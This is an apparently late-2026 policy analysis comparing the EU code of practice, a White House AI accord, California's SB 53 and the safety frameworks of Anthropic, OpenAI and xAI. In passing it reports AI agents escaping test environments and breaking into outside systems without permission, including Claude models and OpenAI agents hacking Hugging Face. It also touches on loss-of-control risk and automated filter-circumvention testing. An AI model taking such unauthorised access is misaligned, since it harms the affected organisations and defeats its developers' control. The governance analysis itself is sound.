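The companies that signed in full had different views of the code. Anthropic said that it reflected principles the company already supported. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the Act and the code would slow down AI in Europe, especially if regulators departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Google signed anyway, which suggests that it thought not signing would be worse.

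xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Its choice is useful evidence because it separates the chapters. A developer that objected mainly to the cost of safety testing would have refused the Safety and Security chapter first, and xAI accepted only that one. However, the chapter leaves each company to set its own risk limits, so accepting it may not have seemed very costly.

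Meta refused to sign any of the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also thought it would hold back European companies wanting to build on advanced models.

Kaplan's objection that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Article 55 requires a company to test its model but does not explicitly require it to hire outside evaluators, as the code usually does. His objection about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the code has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires. Copyright alone cannot explain why Meta refused the whole code, because Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

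Meta may have had more to lose because it had built its AI strategy around models whose weights anyone could download, and it could not recall downloaded copies if the AI Office later objected to its risk assessment. But Mistral also publishes weights and signed in full. Mistral is French, so it has a stronger interest in good relations with European regulators and fewer ways to avoid them.

Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments either, so their absence fits a general preference for domestic pledges. Z.ai did sign in Seoul, which makes its absence harder to explain. A Chinese company with few European customers would gain little from an easier relationship with the AI Office, and the safety chapter doesn't apply to companies whose models fall outside the Act's systemic-risk category.

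Nationality does little to explain how American companies responded to the EU code. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta are all based in the United States and face the same European law, but their responses ranged from full acceptance to refusal.

### What a company outside the code must still do

Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act. If Meta had trained the model that finds flaws in hospital software and offered it in the EU, it would still have to test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. It would also need the documents and copyright policy that Article 53 requires.

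A company that rejected the code would have more freedom in how it complied with EU law. For example, it might persuade the Commission that its own staff had tested the model well enough without outside evaluators. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, companies outside the code should explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, which makes the code a benchmark for them too. They may also receive more requests for information.

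xAI is in both positions. It can rely on the code for safety and security, but has to show that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

For a person in Lyon, the difference between a signatory and a non-signatory is smaller than the headlines about Meta's refusal suggested, because the law protects that person in both cases. Signing mainly lets the Commission, and anyone reading the code, know which steps to expect from a company.

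### One page from Washington

Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The executives were xAI's Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general, not to machines that are cleverer than people. Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "AI", and for now the two mean the same, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

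The accord followed several embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents.

Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company to set up four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and makes sure that the models do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent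 board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

If the hospital-software developer had signed only the accord, it should discover the model's new ability through its monitoring, and the internal team and the auditor should notice if the monitoring failed. But the accord does not specify how dangerous the model could be before the developer had to hold back the release.

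The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. This leaves the same gap as certification in the chemical industry, because an auditor who confirms that controls are "operating as intended" may be confirming that weak controls work as the company designed them.

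Breaking the accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the accord with the EU's fines of up to 3 percent of turnover.

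Other laws might still give the promise some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and it was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The FTC could examine a company that announced an independent audit and never arranged one. Arnold & Porter add that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a model later caused an accident, a court might ask why its developer had skipped precautions that its competitors had publicly called critical. State laws such as California's SB 53 apply whether or not a developer signed.

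### Why sign in Washington but not in Brussels

Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give Americans and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended. He called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

Meta's decisions to sign the accord and reject the code are consistent with its stated objections to the code. The accord is a single page that no regulator enforces, so it creates little legal uncertainty, and the US has no corresponding law for it to go beyond. Signing it also pleased a president who wanted the industry to police itself, while signing the code would have pleased officials whom Meta was publicly criticising.

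*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes growing calls to regulate AI at the time of the signing. The companies may therefore have hoped to make a law seem less urgent. But Trump had already rejected such a law, so the accord also resembles the programmes in Lyon's model, which governments run when they cannot or will not pass anything stronger.

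Looser terms did not consistently attract more companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the looser White House accord after staying out of the EU code, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and may have had little reason to sign a code for model providers. Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House meeting but did not sign. Strict safety terms are unlikely to have put them off, since both companies had already accepted the more demanding European text.

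### The two texts compared

| | EU code, Safety and Security chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models with systemic risk under the AI Act | "Frontier models", with no stated threshold |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and others the company identifies | Areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that access systems in unintended ways |
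| If the risk is too high | Do not proceed until it is acceptable | Fix the problem |
| Outside review | Outside experts evaluate the model, with exceptions | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Disclosure | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| Enforcement | Orders and fines under the AI Act | No penalty |
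| Territorial reach | Models on the Union market, wherever the company is based | No territorial limit, but only six companies |

Some of these differences are minor. The code names nuclear and radiological weapons and the accord does not, but the accord's list of areas only gives examples. The management provisions are also similar. The code asks companies to assign oversight of risks, which they can do through a board committee, and to arrange internal checks. A company could probably use the same committee and internal team to follow both documents.

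The code and the accord differ in substance on manipulation. Suppose a chatbot proves unusually good at persuading lonely people to hand over money or change their vote. A company that has signed the code must assess that risk before release if the harm could be large-scale. Under the accord, a company could reasonably decide that monitoring cyberattacks, biology and chemistry was enough.

The rule about unacceptable risk matters more. Both texts require companies to look for danger, but only the code forbids them to go ahead if they find too much of it. A company with an honest auditor and an attentive board could follow the accord perfectly and still release a model it knew was dangerous, as long as its controls had worked as intended.

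The outside reviewers also do different jobs. An evaluator who tests a model can discover that it helps people make a toxin but may miss that the company's night-time monitoring was switched off, while an auditor of the controls could notice the monitoring failure but miss the toxin. The accord is arguably stricter on outside review, since it contains no exceptions, while the code asks for outside assurance about a company's procedures only "as appropriate". The best arrangement would use both kinds of reviewer.

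The accord may also reach further into a company's internal work. Its controls apply during training, when break-ins like some of those that preceded the accord could happen. The code also requires some testing during development, but the AI Act exempts work before release, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a company only used internally.

Under the code, a public authority sees the framework and the test results and can challenge them, while the accord lets each company decide whether to share its reports. The US government has a separate way to examine models, the voluntary pre-release review that Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Companies can read what the EU expects of them, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller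 developers were unhappy about the secrecy of the US government's rules.

Despite these differences, Americans do not necessarily use less carefully tested models than Europeans. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same models in both places, and the tests they run for the AI Office produce information that is relevant wherever people use the model. American users benefit if the company completes the European assessment before releasing the model anywhere, but not if it releases the model in the United States first and finishes the assessment later, or never offers the model in Europe.

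Who can complain and what happens next vary by country, as with Microsoft's worldwide privacy tools. The White House accord makes no exceptions for particular countries, so on paper an Indonesian is owed the same controls as an American, but neither has a regulator with the power to enforce the accord.

### What had happened by December 2026

The clearest sign of activity under the code is a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that tries to make companies apply the text consistently. By early December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Outsiders could not easily tell how much it had used those powers, because it need not announce every request for information. The EU's investigation of Grok in January 2026 took place under a different law, the Digital Services Act, so it is not an example of their use.

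The White House moved fairly quickly by comparison. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The group also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulation. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said the first meeting had set out a path for putting the accord into practice (RedState, 2026, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*).

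On 3 December, officials met the companies again and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

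The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. An outsider can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor, although the agreement as reported does not require companies to publish the name. Neither CNA nor The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries the Reuters report of the meeting, names an auditor.

The deadlines are in an odd order, since the companies should hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The controls were also supposed to cover "critical areas" that nobody had fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article by the news outlet Semafor. Each company could therefore choose an auditor whose expertise suited its own idea of what was critical.

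The same six companies took part in the December meeting, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, which it had bought. Nvidia remained among them despite a brief gap in Huang's time as chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how he resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him eleven days later. The accord commits the companies as well as the people who signed it, so his departure would not have ended Nvidia's promise.

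Some signatories were also going beyond the accord. *AI #197*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company) and that Amodei had published a five-part plan for AI legislation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

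Congress may answer some of them through legislation. The signatories conceded in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. A president who opposes such a law could still veto it.

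The companies accepted firm dates a month after that election, as one would expect if the threat of a law makes companies promise more. But Clayton had already announced a plan in October for carrying out the accord, so the deadlines might have come regardless of who won.

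## How developers separate voluntary policy from legal compliance

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, legally requires large frontier developers to have safety frameworks. Some of these developers now keep a compliance framework for regulators alongside a voluntary policy.

### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

A framework written under California law must address catastrophic risk, and xAI (2025) quotes the law's definition in its own framework. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

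If a developer breaks its own framework, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove any commitment the company might not keep. "Outside experts will test every model" could become "we may consult outside experts", and the company could move the firmer commitment to a voluntary policy, which the law does not require it to follow.

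However, the incentive is weaker than it looks. Even for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A developer can also change a framework it finds too demanding, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 can still apply to a voluntary policy, because it also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

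### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The company had endorsed the law, arguing that it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as models became more capable or competition intensified. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be.

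Less than two months later, Anthropic rewrote the RSP and dropped its promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. SB 53 could not prevent this, because it binds a company only to its compliance framework. Anthropic did announce the change and publish its reasons.

The compliance framework and the RSP cover different risks. By Anthropic's description, the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, note that the rewritten RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or refers to cyber operations. The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means harms such as threats to human existence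 or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company leaves statutory definitions to its compliance frameworks. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under the compliance framework but would probably fall below the RSP's threshold.

The RSP goes further than the compliance framework on models that Anthropic uses only inside the company. Anthropic promises a public report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some internal ones. If it finds that an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed in public, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with no binding provisions on internal deployment.

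Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's broader criticism of the company by listing decisions that had put it at a disadvantage, including supporting SB 53 and delaying the Mythos model. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but they don't make its promises about internal models enforceable.

### OpenAI's single document for California and Europe

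On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes and kept its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its own approach. The new document is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one that the EU code of practice requires. An American OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States, and an Irish one is responsible in the EU.

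OpenAI's compliance framework, like Anthropic's, covers smaller disasters than its voluntary policy does. If an attacker used a model to shut down a city's hospitals and 200 patients died, the toll would be well above the 50 deaths mentioned in the Frontier Governance Framework but far below the thousands of deaths or serious injuries that the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm.

The compliance framework also has a fairly firm rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further safeguards have reduced that risk enough. The related commitments are looser. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and covers internal use only in some cases.

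When a developer writes one document for two jurisdictions, people in one can benefit from the other's rules. Californians, for example, can read how OpenAI deals with risks that only the EU code requires it to consider. But some commitments still apply in only one jurisdiction, such as OpenAI's promise to update its report on a model if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, which covers only models subject to the EU AI Act.

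### What following the EU code changed at xAI

xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with the Californian law. The version that xAI (2026) dated 30 June follows the steps of the EU code's safety chapter, the only chapter xAI had signed.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law or code it refers to | SB 53 | The EU code |
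| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Tests | Six named benchmarks | Unnamed benchmarks |
| Numerical limits | Two | None |
| Rule for going ahead | Meet the limits, though a release's benefits may outweigh a risk that a benchmark identifies | Develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable |
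| Timing | Reviews before release | The same, plus a full assessment at least once a year and smaller ones after certain events |
| Thieves to guard against | Motivated non-state actors | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors |

The EU code seems to have made xAI's process more complete. The June version covers more risks, repeats the assessment after release, and applies the rule about unacceptable risk to development as well as sale. It also describes more ways to learn about harm after release, such as incident forms and monitoring public forums.

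But outsiders lost two limits they could have checked xAI's models against. In December, xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also promised that they would be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Neither limit was strict. With a model just inside the first limit, someone who asked 14 restricted questions would have had about an even chance of getting at least one answered, if each attempt were independent.

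The June version of xAI's framework still refers to "risk tiers" but does not describe any. Two of its sentences about weighing the remaining risk are identical to sentences in the framework OpenAI published a month earlier, which sets out tiers for three of OpenAI's four risks. xAI may have borrowed the wording, or both companies may have used the same template. Either way, a company can use the language of a risk assessment before it has finished the work the assessment requires.

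These changes count somewhat against the idea that SB 53 leads companies to promise less. xAI included both numbers in the document it wrote to comply with SB 53, despite the threat of a Californian penalty. They disappeared when xAI adopted the format of the EU code, which allows a company to publish a summary and send the full framework to the AI Office. The numbers may still be in a version that only regulators can see. If the June document also replaced the earlier one in California, as its identical title suggests, California's Attorney General can no longer hold xAI to the numbers.

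SB 53 did not clearly lead any of the three companies to promise less overall. Anthropic weakened its commitments most in a document the law does not require it to follow, and it attributed that change to competition. The law may still have affected which documents companies put their promises in. Anthropic and OpenAI describe to regulators how they manage a fairly wide range of risks, and keep their most ambitious goals in policies that regulators cannot directly enforce.

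### Harmful manipulation at OpenAI

OpenAI dropped one of these risks, persuasion, from its voluntary policy shortly before the EU code required the company to consider it. The first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical, and promised to release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release.

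In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. After this change, a high persuasion score would no longer trigger the framework's rule against release.

The final EU code came out three months later, with harmful manipulation as one of its four mandatory risks, and OpenAI signed it. The Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but says it is still in the early stages of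 working out how to assess manipulation. The framework includes a three-tier table for each of the other risks, but for manipulation it mentions a "risk tier" without setting one out.

OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because a campaign that posts mediocre messages from 5,000 fake accounts may do more damage than one eloquent chatbot, and testing the model would not reveal the accounts. The argument is less convincing for a chatbot that persuades lonely people to hand over money, because monitoring would detect that only after some of them had paid. OpenAI also tested models for persuasion before release under its earlier policy, so it can do at least some of this work in advance.

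The other two companies' documents contain even less on harmful manipulation. xAI added it to its list of risks in June 2026 but described specific measures only for the other three. Anthropic had signed the whole EU code but did not mention manipulation when it listed the risks covered by its compliance framework.

So far, the EU's rule has visibly changed OpenAI's document more than its conduct. OpenAI mainly proposes to monitor use after release, much as it did when it dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy. The fuller framework it sends to the AI Office may contain tests that the public cannot see, and the Commission can now ask for evidence of them. California's SB 53 does not mention manipulation in its definition of catastrophic risk, but OpenAI has included manipulation in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. If OpenAI made a more specific promise there, California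 might be able to enforce it, even though only the EU asked for it.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Voluntary policies can also vary with what competitors do. Until 2026, Anthropic had a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The commitment always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

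Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, keeps this split. The table shows three of its thresholds.

| When AI can | Anthropic's plan as a company | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
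|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires security against most theft attempts by states |
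| Dramatically speed up AI research | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, test models for dangerous tendencies and publish the findings | Make the argument for state-backed users, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves |

Anthropic has carried out at least part of its own plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its filters on biological weapons. The goal was to match everything that participants in its public reward programme could find, and Anthropic itself judged that it had succeeded.

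The recommendations bind Anthropic only under conditions set out in Appendix A of the policy. Two of the three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the table's last threshold. It would consider that threshold met if, for example, it observed or expected two years' worth of normal AI progress in a single year, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
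|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
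| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to develop highly capable models, and one competitor is careful while the other is reckless. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't ahead, and the second applies only if every competitor is careful. Under the third, Anthropic would try to copy the careful company's affordable safeguards, but would not have to delay development until it had. So when the pressure to race is greatest, a single reckless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay.

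Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies unless the company has clear or strong evidence, and it admits that it often won't have enough information about its competitors. When it doesn't, it says it will use its best judgement.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

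The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Suppose we give each company's safeguards an invented score from 0 to 10. OpenAI starts at 8 and may drop to 6 if a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 3. Anthropic starts at 5 and rises to 8 if all the relevant competitors reach 8. Without good evidence about competitors, OpenAI stays at 8 and Anthropic at 5.

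Neither rule mentions countries, and at any given time each gives users in Lyon and Jakarta the same voluntary promise. But competitors' conduct depends partly on the laws they face. If one country lets a developer release a dangerous model, companies elsewhere may weaken their protections for users everywhere, including in countries with strict laws, though those laws can limit the damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes no exception for competitors' conduct, so OpenAI would still have to follow that document's release rule if a rival acted recklessly.

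### Anthropic passes its own threshold

On 10 November 2026, days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for a dramatic speed-up of AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the statement to investors was about the direction of the company's research.

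METR, an outside non-profit, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold months earlier. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research in July and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic decides when its models cross such a threshold, so it also has a lot of control over when its promises to delay could apply.

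Even so, passing the threshold probably did not trigger a promise to delay. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei says the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so it is hard to argue that no competitor will soon have a model similar to Anthropic's. Several developers also received weak grades from the Future of Life Institute, so it is unlikely that every relevant competitor could make a strong argument for safety.

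Anthropic still moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its security and alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The RSP permits this, since Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate. The delay shows that Anthropic can afford to do more than its written commitments require, at least for six weeks. But outsiders could not have relied on it in advance, and a longer delay would have cost the company more.

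### The argument over depending on competitors

Anthropic defends its conditional promises as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could have required expensive safeguards or a pause.

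Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough. If national regulators do this, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom". Suppose a developer's test shows that its model cannot help make a virus. French regulators reject the test because the testers did not try hard enough to get round the model's safeguards, but regulators elsewhere accept it. The developer could then release the model in the more lenient countries without running a harder test, even though those countries and France all legally require it to prove that the model is safe.

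An international system could also make some safeguards less expensive. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models from the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to guard their model weights against one another. If American and Chinese developers both joined, each might need less protection against the other.

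The thezvi newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the policy requires nothing before Anthropic releases a model, and that the company commits to safety only when it is ahead. The second objection is too strong, because Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections whatever its competitors do, and its promise to match careful competitors applies even when it is not ahead. The first is more serious, because Anthropic can publish a report concluding that a model is very risky, explain why the benefits justify going ahead, and release it. If competitors' models play a major part in that justification, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

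Critics also disagree about what Anthropic gave up. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader argues that a promise to delay "if needed" would be a strange way to say that Anthropic would delay only if others did too. Williams and Freund acknowledge the old exception but say Anthropic let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep, and they think the new risk reports partly make up for the loss.

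They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. The collective-action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic left these out, because neither would put it at much of a competitive disadvantage. The argument is strongest for long pauses and very expensive security, and much weaker for inexpensive procedures.

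Williams and Freund add that if competition is the main problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its chief executive has since set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As Mathur describes them, they would let regulators block the release, internal use and even training of a model the regulators considered too dangerous. Calvin is unconvinced, partly because a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Even a strong American law would restrain Anthropic's foreign competitors only where they did business in the United States, so Anthropic could still cite a reckless developer abroad as a reason not to delay beyond what the law required.

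## Which AI safety commitments can differ between countries

Anyone drafting an industry-wide policy has to decide which commitments companies may vary from country to country. The decision depends mostly on whether the harm from doing less in one country would stay there, whether the company can confine the measure to that country, and whether local law requires the measure, forbids it, or does neither.

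Suppose a developer considers switching off two chatbot filters in one country. One stops the chatbot from explaining how to grow cannabis, and the other stops it from helping people make a dangerous virus. Growing cannabis mostly affects people in that country, and their government may have legalised it, so the developer can reasonably follow local law. A virus would spread abroad, so the developer should keep the virus filter on even if no local law requires it.

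People in one country can choose their own safety measure only when the harm would stay in that country and the company can easily limit the measure to that country. If the harm would cross borders, the commitment should be the same everywhere. If the harm is local but the company can't limit the measure to one country, everyone gets the same measure, so the company has to find a level it can defend everywhere or stay out of some countries. If a country's law forbids a measure, the company needs a procedure for handling legal conflicts, like the Global Network Initiative's.

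The table applies the questions to eight commitments, assuming that no local law forbids the measure.

| Commitment | Would the harm stay in the country? | Can the company confine the measure to it? | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | No | No | Nothing below the common standard |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No | No | Which officials receive the results |
| Halting training | No | No | Nothing |
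| Limiting internal use | Often not | Only by office | Reports to officials |
| Blocking help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | No | Yes | Extra safeguards only |
| Reporting incidents | Often not | Yes | Recipients, forms and shorter deadlines |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Often not | Yes | Legal remedies |
| Rules on content and minors | Mostly | Yes | Most rules, above a minimum |

### Measures taken before release

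A developer offers the same trained model everywhere, so most of what it does before release cannot differ by country. If it promised to halt training only in some countries, it could avoid halting by moving the training to computers in another country.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers the most capable models, also sets security requirements that don't vary by country. A company must protect a model's weights until it publishes or deletes them. The chapter exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption depends on what is available worldwide, so it doesn't justify weaker security at a data centre in a country with weak laws.

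A company can test a model before releasing it in one country but not in another, because it can choose a different release date for each. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff to the Californian and European rules, note that the EU code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. If a developer released the model in Indonesia at the start of that period and in France a month later, Indonesians would use it untested in the meantime, and anything it helped someone build there could reach France too. A promise to test before release should therefore mean before the first release anywhere.

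Limits on internal use are also hard to vary by country. A company could let engineers use a model in one country's office but not in another's, but a model that escapes its controls can attack computers in any country. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such incidents are often international and likely to recur. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where the EU was affected, and what they changed afterwards.

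### Safeguards that a company could switch off by country

Attackers can look for a country without filters against biological and cyber misuse, which are the most tempting safeguards to vary because they are so easy to switch off. In an invented example, 100 people around the world want help with an attack, and a filter stops 95 of them. The developer then drops the filter in one country, and 30 of the 100 live there or can reach that version from abroad. All 30 now get help, as do about 3 or 4 of the other 70, so the total rises from 5 to 33 or 34. The increase depends mainly on how many attackers can reach the unfiltered version, and very little on the size of the country.

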